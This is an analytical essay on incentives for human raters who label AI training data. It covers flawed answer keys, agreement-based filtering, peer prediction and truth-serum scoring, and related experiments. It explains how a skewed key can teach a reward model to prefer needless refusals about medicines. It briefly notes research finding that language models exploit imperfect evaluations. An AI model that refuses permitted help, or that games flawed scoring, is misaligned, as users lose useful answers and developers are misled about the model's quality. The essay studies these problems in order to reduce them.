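| Right on items where the key is right | 95% | 90% |
| Right on items where the key is wrong | 95% | 10% |
| Right overall | 95% | 82% |
| Matches the key overall | 86% | 90% |

The honest rater matches the key on 86% of the items. Both are right on 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90), and both make the same mistake on 0.5% (0.05 × 0.10). A pass mark of 88% therefore removes the honest rater but keeps the worse one.

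With 100 gold questions, about a third of honest raters are lucky enough to reach 88 matches and pass, compared with about 80% of those who have learned the quirk. With 1,000 gold questions, only about 4% of honest raters pass, while more than 98% of the others do. An employer who responds to doubts about quality by adding gold questions will therefore remove the better raters more reliably.

Suppose the raters are split evenly between the two kinds, and the employer uses 100 gold questions. After the test, honest raters make up only about 30% of those who remain, and the share of correct labels falls from 88.5% to 86%. Agreement with the key rises from 88% to about 89%, so by the employer's measure the test has slightly improved the work.

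Even a test with a flawed key can be well worth using when many raters aren't trying. If a third group of the same size flips coins on every item, only about 76% of the labels are correct at the start. Hardly any coin-flipper can reach 88 matches out of 100, so removing everyone who fails leaves about 86% correct, as before.

The employer could do better still by lowering the pass mark. At 80%, nearly all honest raters would pass and the coin-flippers would still fail, so about 88% of the labels would be correct. A rater who never makes a mistake can expect to match a yes/no key only as often as the key is right. An employer whose key is wrong on 15% of the items should therefore expect a perfect rater to score 85%, and would be wrong to dismiss people for scoring 84%.

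A wrong key can also rank those it scores in the wrong order, as has happened with AI benchmarks. Jin and colleagues corrected a sample of 100 database questions and retested 16 AI systems. One system rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to first. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. An employer who used such a key to rank raters and select the top half would probably keep many of the wrong people.

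### Votes that count for less, and votes that all go wrong

An employer can also keep all the raters, collect several labels for each item, and give more weight to raters who do well on the gold questions. A standard rule weights each vote by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rater's accuracy. If the employer uses agreement with the key as p, the honest rater gets a weight of 1.82 and the rater who has learned the quirk gets 2.20. Their true accuracies would give weights of 2.94 and 1.52, so the honest rater's vote should count for nearly twice as much as the other's.

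In this example, the reversed weights do less harm than removal. Suppose six honest raters call a response safe and five who have learned the quirk call it unsafe. A simple majority gives the right answer, but the weighted vote gives the wrong one, by 10.99 to 10.89. In smaller groups, the weights would change the result only if the vote was tied. An employer who is unsure of the key may therefore do less damage by weighting votes than by dismissing people, although the quirk still spreads if raters adapt.

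More votes may not fix errors that come from the answer key, but they do help with independent mistakes. If five raters each mislabel 20% of yes/no items, independently of one another, the majority is wrong on only about 6% of items. With 25 raters, the majority is wrong on fewer than one item in a thousand.

But if all five raters follow the same quirk, the majority is wrong whenever the quirk applies, and the same is true with 25 or 1,000 raters. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), adding labels is useful only if each label is a noisy sample of the same stable preference that the employer wants to measure. When raters have learned a quirk, their labels are instead samples of what they expect the auditor to say.

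Adding votes can increase the errors caused by a quirk, even if only some raters follow it. If each rater has a 60% chance of following it on an item, a single rater gets the item wrong 60% of the time, a majority of five 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 85% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the error rate falls to 32% with five raters and 15% with 25. More votes make the label more likely to match the answer most raters tend to give, whether or not that answer is true.

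### Choosing labellers who agree with researchers

AI developers have also selected labellers for agreement before the main work began. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that agreement with OpenAI's researchers was one of four criteria for choosing InstructGPT's labellers. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that Meta screened its Llama 2 labellers for alignment with the company's quality criteria.

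It is harder to find out what developers do now. Chalkidis read the public documents on six families of AI models from five companies, up to the summer of 2025, and found little about how the companies select and train their raters or filter the data. In their earlier paper on preference raters, Liu and colleagues describe scoring raters by their agreement with an expert as "common in practice". This suggests that such selection continues, but doesn't show how many raters it excludes or how often the experts are wrong.

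On questions of fact, the way a company selects raters can spread errors even if the raters don't try to predict the auditor. If it rejects pharmacists because they disagree with its engineers about doses, it will end up with raters who make the engineers' mistakes.

Chalkidis also notes that developers increasingly rely on labels from AI models, which can learn from a key more directly than people do. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, gave AI labellers much the same guidelines as human raters and added up to eight worked examples from a gold set to the instructions for each item. If 10% of the examples were wrong, and the errors were independent, a set of eight would include at least one wrong example 57% of the time. A repeated mistake in the key could do more harm if the software picks examples that resemble the new item, because an item about medicines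 might then come with several examples about medicines that all contain the same mistake.

### What filtering does to majority labels

The choice of raters can matter a lot even without an answer key. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analyzed data from 100 people who had rated requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half also gave ratings about 13 points higher on average.

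Ghafouri and colleagues grouped requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, they compared how much the ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of requests. Raters whose ratings varied less within themes counted as more consistent. They then repeatedly drew five raters, either from everyone or from only one half, and checked whether most of the five rated a given request above the midpoint of the scale.

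The 18.6% figure may overstate the effect of removing inconsistent raters. According to an appendix, the verdict changed on 17 requests when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The total of 28 would be 18.6% of about 150 requests. If the 18.6% combines the two, removing inconsistent raters alone changed about 11% of the verdicts. Some of these requests may also have been close calls, where the verdict could change whenever a different five people vote.

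It isn't clear that the filter kept the better raters either. Two requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who rates a request for advice on avoiding self-injury low and a request for methods high has made a sensible distinction, but their ratings vary more within the theme, so they look less consistent than someone who rates both high. This could partly explain why the more consistent raters were also stricter.

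Some raters were erratic. One gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. In another dataset, someone rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, as 10, 50 and 100. An employer has good reason to want fewer labels like these, but even a reasonable filter can shift the labels in one direction, because the people it removes differ from the rest in more than carelessness.

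An over-cautious answer key would probably move harm labels the same way, since more permissive raters would fail more often. But the experiment didn't test this, because its filter compared raters with themselves, not with an auditor. The harm ratings, from *PluriHarms* (2026), are also limited to raters based in the United States and to users' requests, not chatbots' responses. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering makes reward models better or worse.

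### What the reward model learns

A reward model learns from whatever labels remain, and it learns the preferences raters adopted to match a key in the same way as the ones they hold. Suppose the items in the removal example are comparisons, and the quirk is that the key marks a needless refusal as better than a safe, correct answer about medicines. In such comparisons, honest raters choose the refusal 5% of the time, and raters who have learned the quirk choose it 90% of the time.

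With equal numbers of both kinds of rater, 47.5% of the labels favour the refusal. By the usual formula linking preferences to scores, the reward model would score the correct answer about 0.1 points higher. After the 88% pass mark has removed most of the honest raters, 64.5% of the labels favour the refusal, even though no rater has changed their mind, and the reward model scores the refusal about 0.6 points higher.

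Training for high scores can amplify this modest preference until the chatbot refuses nearly every question about medicines, even though more than a third of the labels favoured answering.

Scattered errors have a much milder effect. If 95% of careful raters prefer the correct answer, the reward model should score it about 2.9 points higher. If random mistakes then reverse 10% of the labels, 86% of the labels still favour the correct answer, and its lead shrinks to about 1.8 points.

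Wu's experiments also suggest that reward models can tolerate a good deal of error overall. The reward signal Wu measured fell by half only when between one-sixth and one-third of the labels were corrupted. But in the medicines example, the wrong labels on the affected items reverse the reward model's preference on every one of those items, even though they make up only about 6% of all labels. A developer who looked only at the total share of wrong labels would see little cause for concern.

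Testing the reward model on labels held back from the same project wouldn't reveal the problem, because those labels contain the same error. A reward model that had learned to prefer refusals would look more accurate than one that hadn't. To catch the mistake, the developer would again need an outside expert who had no part in the feedback.

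## Experiments on whether paying for agreement harms accuracy

Calculations of how a wrong answer key biases a reward model rest on the assumption that raters will give up what they believe in order to match someone, which only experiments can test. A direct test would pay raters for matching an auditor with a known quirk, let them see enough of the auditor's answers to learn it, and compare their labels with answers established some other way. Several experiments come close, but none does all of this. One of the largest even found that workers did better when they stood to lose money by disagreeing with each other.

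### Workers who did better when they had to agree

Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, assigned 2,159 online workers to fourteen groups, each with a different financial or social incentive scheme or none. The workers answered five questions about the content of a website, and the control group got an average of 2.08 right.

Only two schemes did significantly better than that. A penalty for disagreeing with the majority added 0.46 correct answers. A prompt based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method in which people also predict how others will answer, added 0.47. Rewarding workers for accuracy added only 0.14, which could easily have been due to chance.

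Shaw and his co-authors concluded that thinking about their peers' answers made workers engage more with the task. This is plausible because it is hard to guess what other people will say about a website without looking at it. The result is also strong evidence against the view that paying for agreement always makes labels worse.

This result is weaker evidence against the narrower worry about learned quirks. The workers did the task once and got no feedback, so they could not learn where the majority tended to go wrong. They had little to go on except the website, and in that position the best guess at the majority's answer is usually whatever seems true.

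The experiment counted an answer as correct if research assistants had agreed on it. This is a reasonable standard for describing a website, but it meant the experiment tested whether an incentive to agree with other workers brought workers closer to the assistants' shared answers. If the assistants and most workers made the same mistake, a worker who copied it would have counted as accurate.

Workers did worse than chance on one of the five questions. The majority may well have been wrong on it, and if so, the penalty fell on the workers who were right. The average gain of 0.46 correct answers doesn't show how the penalty affected this question, because a gain of 0.14 on each of the other four and a loss of 0.10 on this one would produce the same total.

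A later study by Huang and Fu more strongly supported paying workers for agreement. Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, report that its workers counted the nouns in a list of 30 English words, and that a bonus for matching one randomly chosen worker improved accuracy more than a bonus for matching a gold standard. But Faltings and his co-authors point out that both studies used tasks in which no answer was much more likely than the others beforehand. A worker who wanted to match a stranger without counting would have had no obvious number to write down.

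### Predicting people who know more

The best evidence that people can predict a judge without losing accuracy comes from forecasting. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters into groups and paying each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. An organiser could then reward forecasts about things nobody will ever observe, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented. In the main experiment, some participants tried to predict superforecasters' forecasts.

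In early June 2021, participants forecast quantities such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices for the end of the month. Each received $5, and five people in each group won another $100. Depending on the group, the winners were those whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes, those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters or, in the control group, people drawn at random.

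The typical participant who predicted the superforecasters was 0.18 standard deviations more accurate than the typical control participant. The advantage was nearly the same, at 0.19, for those scored on real outcomes. On a second measure, which accounted for the width of each person's range, people scored on real outcomes did slightly better than those who predicted the superforecasters (p = 0.03), but both groups beat the control. The two incentives also produced similar effort, with a median time of 44 minutes for people who predicted the superforecasters and 41 for those scored on outcomes, compared with 37 for the control group.

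These participants had a very good auditor in the superforecasters, who were more accurate than the control group by about half a standard deviation. Lehmann notes that the superforecasters were themselves scored on real outcomes. They therefore had no reason to guess what anyone else would say.

The theory behind the method also relies on a reference with no known bias. Karger and colleagues assume that a forecaster loses α times the squared distance between the forecast and the truth, because honest people care about the truth, and π times the squared distance between the forecast and other people's average, because of the prize. If the others are unbiased, the forecaster does best to report an honest estimate, and a larger prize simply buys more work. But suppose everyone knows that the reference forecast is too high by an amount b. The best report is then too high by

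b × π / (α + π).

If the forecaster cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, they adopt three quarters of the error. A larger prize therefore makes the forecaster adopt more of the error, which is the same drawback as a steeper bonus has for the essay grader who minds lying.

Karger et al. concede that forecasters who expect their colleagues to be biased may misreport, and suggest recruiting people with strong records. They also point out that a forecaster who has read a relevant article in an uncommon language does best to ignore it if he or she suspects that nobody on the other team has seen it. To remedy this, they suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

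This remedy works only if whoever finds the article tells the rest of the team, because one informed person in 50 hardly moves a median. Karger and colleagues recommend that teammates share information freely, but raters who label alone have no teammates to share it with.

Paying people according to other people's answers can at least get them to work harder. Lehmann describes a 2025 experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee in which participants had to say which of two boxes was the "true" one. Before choosing, they could draw a marble from the true box as a clue, but only after doing an extra unpaid task. People who could win bets on what others would choose did more of these tasks than people on a flat fee, though fewer than people who could win bets on the true box itself. Those who did more tasks also chose more accurately. Participants received a full explanation of how the bets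 paid, which is rare in this field. However, everyone's clues came from the true box, so the best way to predict the others' choices was to find out which box that was.

### Players who learned what pays

Results were much worse in a game where people could watch one another's answers and adapt. In *Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues, players on Mechanical Turk acted as children at Halloween. In each round, the children visited one of two types of house, chosen at random. One type gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both gave out gummy bears the rest of the time. Each child secretly received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was. The clown couldn't check, so he paid each child by comparing the claim with another child's. This is a simple form of peer prediction, which uses a formula to score people's answers against one another's, without an answer key.

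In the first version, three players played 20 rounds together. A player whose claim matched the other child's earned $1.50 if both said M&M's and $1.20 if both said gummy bears. A player whose claim didn't match earned 10 cents for saying M&M's or 30 cents for saying gummy bears. Each player received their average earnings per round as a bonus.

Each child in this game does best by telling the truth if the others do too, because a child who gets M&M's has a 59% chance that another child also got them, compared with 34% for a child who gets a gummy bear. Honest players earn 91 cents a round on average. But if all three say M&M's every time, they each earn $1.50 and the clown learns nothing about which sweets they got.

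Many groups discovered this. Everyone was following the M&M's strategy in 8% of games at the start and about 46% at the end, while only about 5% of games ended with everyone honest. This shift can start easily, because under the payment rule a child holding a gummy bear does better to say M&M's if there is more than about a 21% chance that the other child always says it, even if everyone else is honest.

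The experimenters then tried to make coordination harder by paying $1.50 for either kind of match. In 36% of these games, players settled on gummy bears, whose only advantage was that children received them 55% of the time. Some players said afterwards that they had deliberately chosen gummy bears because others were more likely to have them.

Two other versions used four players and more complicated payments. One made it unprofitable for all four to give the same answer, and the other paid them only 15 cents a round for doing so, compared with an expected 50 cents for honesty. Few groups settled on a single answer, but none settled on honesty. In the first version, more than half of the players played almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what would pay.

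When players instead received a flat 90 cents a round, two thirds told the truth in every round. Gao and her co-authors conclude that peer prediction may do harm when answering honestly takes about as much effort as answering strategically.

The game makes flat pay look better than it would in ordinary labelling. A player only had to look at a sweet to know the truth, whereas a rater may have to read two long answers and check a dose. Players on flat pay also played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so the groups differed in more than how they were paid. The instructions presented a false claim as an acceptable move, which few employers would do. Faltings and colleagues object that a repeated game that takes no serious effort is far from normal crowd work.

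The repetition is less of a weakness if raters stay on a project for months and regularly see the key's answers. The players in *Trick or Treat* had to learn the habits of people whose habits were also changing, and many managed it in a game that typically lasted five minutes. An auditor's fixed quirk should be easier to learn. However, the players could find one answer that paid in every round, while a rater has to notice which kind of item triggers the quirk and may see only a few examples.

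*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes that experimenters disagree about whether people settle on useless answers in practice, but calls the evidence that this matters compelling. Some of the more favourable results come from ordinary settings. Lehmann cites a trial in which students graded each other's work and another in which online workers reported on themselves. In both, a related scoring method improved the data slightly but significantly, although it isn't clear whether the participants understood the method.

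### A planted hint

Faltings and colleagues came closer to testing a rater who knows what answer others expect. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk to count the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd, where the right answer was 34. Some workers read that earlier data showed an average of 60 devices per image. Others read the same sentence with the number 34, and others saw no hint.

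The experimenters combined these hints with different kinds of pay. Some workers received a flat fee. Others got one cent plus a four-cent bonus, either for a "reasonable count" or for coming within one of another worker's count. Another group worked under the Peer Truth Serum, which pays more for matching another worker on an unexpected answer. In this experiment, a match near the number in the hint earned one cent, and a match anywhere else earned six. The last group read the truth-serum text from Shaw's experiment. The table gives the distance between the average count and 34.

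| Pay | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of 5 cents | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| Flat fee of 1 cent | 0.15 | 2.84 | 4.26 |
| Bonus for a "reasonable count" | 2.25 | 6.66 | 9.10 |
| Bonus for matching another worker | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Peer Truth Serum | not tested | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Truth-serum text | 7.23 | 11.74 | 8.16 |

The false hint misled people even on a flat fee. Their average count was wrong by 5.63, about a fifth of the distance from 34 to 60. The answers had no peak at 60, so people didn't simply copy the hint. They seem to have counted, but with the hint influencing their count.

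The error was smaller with the bonus for matching another worker than with the five-cent fee, at 3.34 instead of 5.63, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The bonus could have increased the error, because workers could guess that others had read the same hint, and 60 was an obvious answer to choose. There was no sign in this experiment that paying for agreement drew people towards the false answer.

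The experiment doesn't show that paying for agreement helped, either. Workers on a flat fee of one cent, the same guaranteed pay as in the bonus groups, had an error of 2.84 with the false hint and 0.15 with no hint, both slightly better than with the matching bonus. The experimenters added this group to check whether the higher advertised fee attracted different workers, and they don't believe that it explains their results. But this group's results remove most of the case for the matching bonus.

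The Peer Truth Serum did much better than the five-cent fee, cutting the error from 5.63 to 0.80 (p = 0.009). Its advantage over the ordinary matching bonus narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The scheme may have made workers count properly and trust what they saw, rather than simply infer that 60 was wrong because a number away from it paid six times as much. If that inference were the only effect, the same payments should have driven workers away from 34 when the hint was correct, but the error of 2.17 was no worse than under the other schemes.

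To set these payments, however, the experimenters had to know which answer the workers were biased towards. They knew because they had planted that answer themselves, in a single sentence that workers read once during a task worth about five cents. No worker lost a bonus for failing to write 60, whereas a rater would if the auditor believed the answer was 60.

### Telling people that honesty pays

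The last row of the table casts some doubt on Shaw's result. The text that had been one of the two best schemes in the website experiment came last with no hint and with the false hint, and second to last with the correct hint. With no hint, the average count was off by more than seven, compared with about one under the five-cent fee. Many workers seem not to have understood the task. Under this scheme, 28.5% found it difficult, compared with 9% under the others, and 78% thought the instructions were clear, compared with 95%.

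In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen tested a similar text on questions of opinion. In an earlier experiment, Schoenegger had found that the truth serum significantly changed people's answers to four of seven questions on subjects such as torture, modesty and free will. The new study put the same seven questions to 706 participants from Britain. It was a registered report, meaning that reviewers accepted the plan before the researchers collected any data.

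One group read that an algorithm from MIT would score how truthful and informative their answers were, and that the top third would earn an extra £1. These participants also predicted how everyone else would answer. A control group received only the basic fee. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any of the seven questions, though one question had a p-value of 0.007006, just above the researchers' threshold of 0.007. The average effect was 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.117 in the original study. This study was too small to rule out effects below about 0.1.

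Two more groups help test whether thinking about peers changes how people answer. One predicted other people's answers without any bonus, and the other could earn the bonus without making predictions alongside their answers. Compared with the control group, predictions alone made a significant difference on one of the seven questions, and the bonus alone made none. This is weak support for Shaw's explanation. Since the questions asked for opinions, nobody could tell whether a change in the answers made them more accurate or more honest.

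In most other experiments on truth serums, as in this one, the experimenters tell people that honesty will earn them the most but don't explain the scoring. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding truthful answers that nobody can check, calls this the intimidation method, because it would work just as well with no scoring method behind it. He finds that it generally works. In experiments by Weaver and Prelec, people read a list of real and invented names and said which ones they recognised. Some earned a little for every name they claimed to know. Telling people that honesty paid best removed nearly all of the exaggeration.

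A prompt telling people that honesty pays best could improve work in one experiment and fail in another, partly because its effect depends on whether people understand and believe it. The message can also be false. Lehmann mentions a study in which truthful respondents did not maximise their expected rewards, and he warns that people who discover this may stop trusting instructions. Raters who have lost points for correct answers would have good reason to doubt an employer who told them that honesty pays best.

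In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, the researchers said nothing about honesty. Participants saw their scores change after each answer, and they claimed to know fewer invented names as the survey went on. The experiment had only 27 participants, according to Schoenegger and Verheyen, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that people can learn without any explanation which answers raise their score. Here the score rewarded truthful answers, but people scored against a flawed key could presumably learn its errors in the same way.

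Lehmann concludes that the evidence for these methods is "sparse and weak" and that he cannot yet recommend them for science, policy or business. He mostly blames their complexity, since an incentive can hardly work on people who don't understand how their answers affect their pay. Any rater can understand "you earn more if you match the reviewer", so an agreement score is a more reliable incentive, whether it helps or harms accuracy.

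### An expert as the auditor

Most of these experiments compared people with their peers rather than with anything like an auditor. An exception is a 2011 study by Harris, which Faltings and colleagues describe. Workers scored job applications from 1 to 5 on how well they fitted a job description. Some earned a bonus for agreeing with an experienced recruiter, and others lost money for disagreeing. The incentives significantly improved accuracy, and the bonuses worked best.

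This study may be less useful to employers than it first appears, because there is no obvious correct answer to how well somebody suits a job. If the recruiter's ratings were also used to measure accuracy, the study could only have shown that people agreed with the recruiter more when they were paid to.

A measure like that can hide a loss of accuracy. Suppose workers on flat pay are right on 80% of yes/no items of every kind. A bonus for matching an expert makes them more careful, and they get 85% of ordinary items right. But the expert is always wrong on one recognisable kind of item, which makes up a tenth of the work, and with the bonus, workers get only 20% of those right. Their true accuracy falls from 80% to 78.5%, while their accuracy as measured against the expert rises from 74% to 84.5%.

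The search-relevance experiment by Le and colleagues doesn't fill the gap, since its raters never had to choose between the key and the truth.

In newer work on flawed auditors, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) note that language models exploit evaluations built on imperfect supervision, with deceptive results, and propose peer prediction as a remedy. This makes it more plausible that a flawed score can encourage wrong answers, but it is weak evidence about people. Training adjusts a model towards whatever scores well, while a human rater may dislike giving a false answer, or may never notice that it would score better.

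## Scoring methods that depend less on one auditor

### Checking at random

The simplest way to depend less on an auditor is to use the auditor less often. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, analyse such a scheme for students who grade one another's essays. With probability p, a teaching assistant also grades the essay, and the grader's reward depends on how well the two grades match. Otherwise the grader gets a fixed reward. Students can't tell beforehand which essays the assistant will grade.

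To find the lowest p that works for a rater, let c be the cost of reading an item properly, counted in money. Let G be the extra reward that a careful, honest rater can expect on a checked item, compared with the best a rater could do without reading. Care then adds pG to expected pay and costs c, so it is worthwhile when

p ≥ c / G.

Suppose a rater spends ten cents' worth of time reading an item properly and earns $1.25 for a match on a checked item. Careful raters match 90% of the time and guessers 50%, so G is 40% of $1.25, or 50 cents, and the employer has to check at least 20% of the items.

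The employer could check only 2% of items if it paid $12.50 for each match. A careful rater would still expect 22.5 cents an item, but someone who labels 100 items would face about two checks instead of 20, so their income would depend much more on luck. Gao and her co-authors don't consider the size of the rewards, because they have course marks and points in mind. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, add that harsh enough fines would also make rare checks effective, but that most employers can't reduce a person's pay below zero.

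This scheme avoids the beauty contest because no rater's pay depends on what other raters do. Gao and colleagues mention that a system of this kind worked well in a large university class over three years.

Their proof assumes that the trusted grades are "unbiased (but noisy)". Noise only makes G smaller, but a quirk can make it negative. One example is the auditor who catches 95% of unsafe responses but wrongly flags 60% of the safe ones that mention medicines. If a fifth of the responses about medicines are unsafe, a rater who reads them all and is always right matches this auditor 51% of the time. A rater who sees the word "medicine" and answers "unsafe" without reading further matches 67% of the time.

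Changing the checking rate can't make honest reading the better strategy for raters on those items. More checks raise the reward for following the auditor's quirk, and fewer checks don't remove it, because any item might still be checked. Random checking therefore saves the auditor time but doesn't reduce the auditor's influence.

### Comparing raters with one another

Peer prediction replaces the auditor with other raters. In its simplest form, output agreement, a rater earns a point for giving the same label as another randomly chosen rater. Raters can then earn full marks if they all call every response safe.

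*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, by Dasgupta and Ghosh, corrects this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

score = match − [f₁f₂ + (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)].

Here match is 1 if the two labels agree and 0 if they don't, and f₁ and f₂ are the shares of other items that each rater called unsafe. These shares come from items that the two raters don't have in common, so that real agreement can't affect the estimate of chance agreement.

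If everybody says "safe" every time, they always agree, but their expected agreement by chance is also 100%, so subtracting it leaves a score of zero. Raters who flip coins also score zero on average. Two honest raters who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of items. When half of the responses are unsafe, they would agree on 50% by chance, so they score 0.32. When only a tenth are unsafe, chance agreement rises to about 70% and their score falls to 0.12, so an employer looking for rare problems has to pay nearly three times as much per point to reward the same care.

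Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium under this formula, and that no other equilibrium pays more. Raters would earn the same if they all reported the opposite of what they see, though it's hard to imagine them settling on that. If each item has even a small chance of going to a trustworthy rater, honest work becomes essentially the only equilibrium, and the employer doesn't need to know who the trustworthy raters are. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* extends the method to questions with more than two answers. The extended method uses the data to find which pairs of labels occur together more often than chance, and counts those pairs as agreement.

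The correction would also be useful to an employer who keeps a single auditor. A rater whose matches with the auditor earn a chance-corrected score does best to say "unsafe" whenever the auditor is more likely to flag this response than an average one. If the auditor's error rates a and b are the same for every item, and add up to less than 1, this condition reduces to

q > Q,

where q is the chance that this response is unsafe and Q is the share of all responses that are. The error rates drop out, so an auditor who flags too much across the board no longer gives raters a reason to do the same. However, if only 10% of responses are unsafe, raters do best to flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being unsafe, which may be far more than the employer wants. The medicines quirk also survives, because the auditor really is more likely to flag a response about medicines than an average one.

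### Shortcuts that raters share

Raters can agree because they all read the items or because they all used the same shortcut. Gao and colleagues consider methods that score raters only by comparing their reports, with no prior information about how honest reports should be distributed. They prove that for every such method there is some situation in which all the raters would be better off using a signal that takes no effort to get, such as an essay's length, than reading.

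The proof starts with two kinds of information that the method can get people to report. Suppose the better-paid kind takes no effort to get and the employer wants the other. The formula uses only the reports, so the payments don't depend on which kind the employer wants. Raters earn at least as much for reporting the wrong information, and they save the effort of reading. The proof shows only that such a situation exists for every method, not that every batch of work contains a shortcut that pays better than reading.

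Raters comparing chatbot answers could plausibly coordinate on length instead of quality. Suppose that the first answer is longer in half of the pairs, and that length is unrelated to quality. Raters who all pick the longer answer agree every time and get a chance-corrected score of 0.50, while honest raters who are right 90% of the time get 0.32.

Gao and colleagues show that adding peer prediction can increase the number of spot checks an employer needs. In the earlier example, checking 20% of the items was enough when unchecked items earned a fixed reward. Suppose the employer instead pays 50 cents for matching another rater on those items, and everybody picks the longer answer. A rater who starts reading will match the others only half the time, and so loses an average of 25 cents on each unchecked item, as well as the ten cents of effort. To offset both losses, the employer has to check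 47% of the items.

The employer could settle for a weaker goal, that raters earn more when everyone is honest than when everyone uses the shortcut. Honest raters match one another 82% of the time, so they earn nine cents less per unchecked item than raters who all go by length. Meeting the weaker goal requires checking 32% of items, which is still more than 20%.

The general theorem applies only if using the shortcut would be an equilibrium that pays better than honesty when nobody checked and reading took no effort. Gao and colleagues find that every method of this kind they knew of meets this condition, provided that all raters see the same shortcut and it points to each answer equally often.

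Xu and colleagues dispute the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. They measure a method by the share of items an employer would have to check to get the same effort for the same money. They report that, by this measure, peer prediction can compete with checking a random 20% of items when raters already work fairly hard.

Gao and colleagues want a guarantee that holds even if raters could all switch to a shortcut. Xu and colleagues assume that raters report what they see, and study how much a rater's score responds to a little more effort while everybody else is working. Their result is probably the better guide for a project whose raters never meet and have no obvious shortcut. The older warning from Gao and colleagues seems more relevant when raters share a chat channel or have learned from the same auditor's corrections.

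An employer who knows which shortcut raters are taking can score them in a way that cancels its benefit. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this when raters copy their labels from an AI model. The employer has a model label the items too, and groups them by the model's label. Within each group, a rater gains a point when their label matches another rater's on the same item, and loses one when it matches the other rater's label on a different item. Copiers give nearly the same label throughout a group, so their gains and losses largely cancel. Raters who read the items can still come out ahead by agreeing on where they think the model is wrong.

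To test the method, the team took real labels for chatbot comparisons and social media comments, and replaced some of the labellers with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some guessed, and some nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows how often each score ranked a random real labeller above a random cheat, where 50% is no better than chance. In a tenth of the trials, the result was at or below the figure in brackets.

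| Score | Chatbot comparisons | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 65% (40%) | 60% (40%) |
| Chance-corrected agreement | 70% (43%) | 89% (83%) |
| Chance-corrected, sorted by the model's label | 85% (77%) | 91% (87%) |

Sorting made the biggest difference for chatbot comparisons. Before the correction, GPT-4's labels for these comparisons had more in common with an expert's than two experts' labels had with each other, so ordinary agreement scores would have rewarded copying GPT-4.

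However, the cheats followed simple rules that real cheats may not follow. The method works reliably only if the employer uses the same model as the cheats. Zhang and colleagues also concede that it may miss raters who read the item and then blend their own view with the model's, and that older methods often do better when nobody is copying a model.

The same method should work for other shortcuts. If the employer sorts comparisons by which answer is longer, raters who always pick the longer one score zero instead of 0.50. Sorting by whether a response mentions medicines would remove the credit that raters get for sharing the auditor's quirk, but the employer would have to know about the quirk first.

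### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

A circle of radius 1 that rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3 turns 4 times, not 3 as the ratio of the radii suggests, because the trip around the larger circle adds a turn. Qiu, Carroll and Allen include this puzzle in their slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* and mention that it appeared in 1982 in the SAT, an American college entrance exam, whose question setter got it wrong. Scoring against the setter's answer key would penalise anyone who knew the right answer, and scoring against the majority probably would too.

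Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a score that could reward them. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score for the answer is

ln(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is an average of everybody's predictions (a geometric mean). *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) illustrates the idea with an answer that half of the people give. It is surprisingly common if they predicted 25%, and surprisingly uncommon if they predicted 75%.

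Suppose 20% of the audience say 4, and the average prediction for that answer was 10%. Everyone who said 4 scores ln 2, or about 0.69. The other 80% said 3, for which the average prediction was 90%, and they score about −0.12. The minority therefore scores higher. A second part of the score rewards good predictions. Someone who predicted 10% for the answer 4 would lose about 0.04, while someone who predicted 20% would lose nothing.

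People have a reason to answer honestly because they usually treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A rater who finds a response unsafe expects more raters to say so than a rater who finds it safe does. The first rater therefore expects the average prediction of "unsafe" answers to be too low, because it includes predictions from people who disagree. Each rater should expect their honest answer to be more common than predicted. Prelec shows that this holds even for people who believe they are in a minority. In Keynes's competition, by contrast, a player who expects to be in a minority does better by voting for somebody else's favourite.

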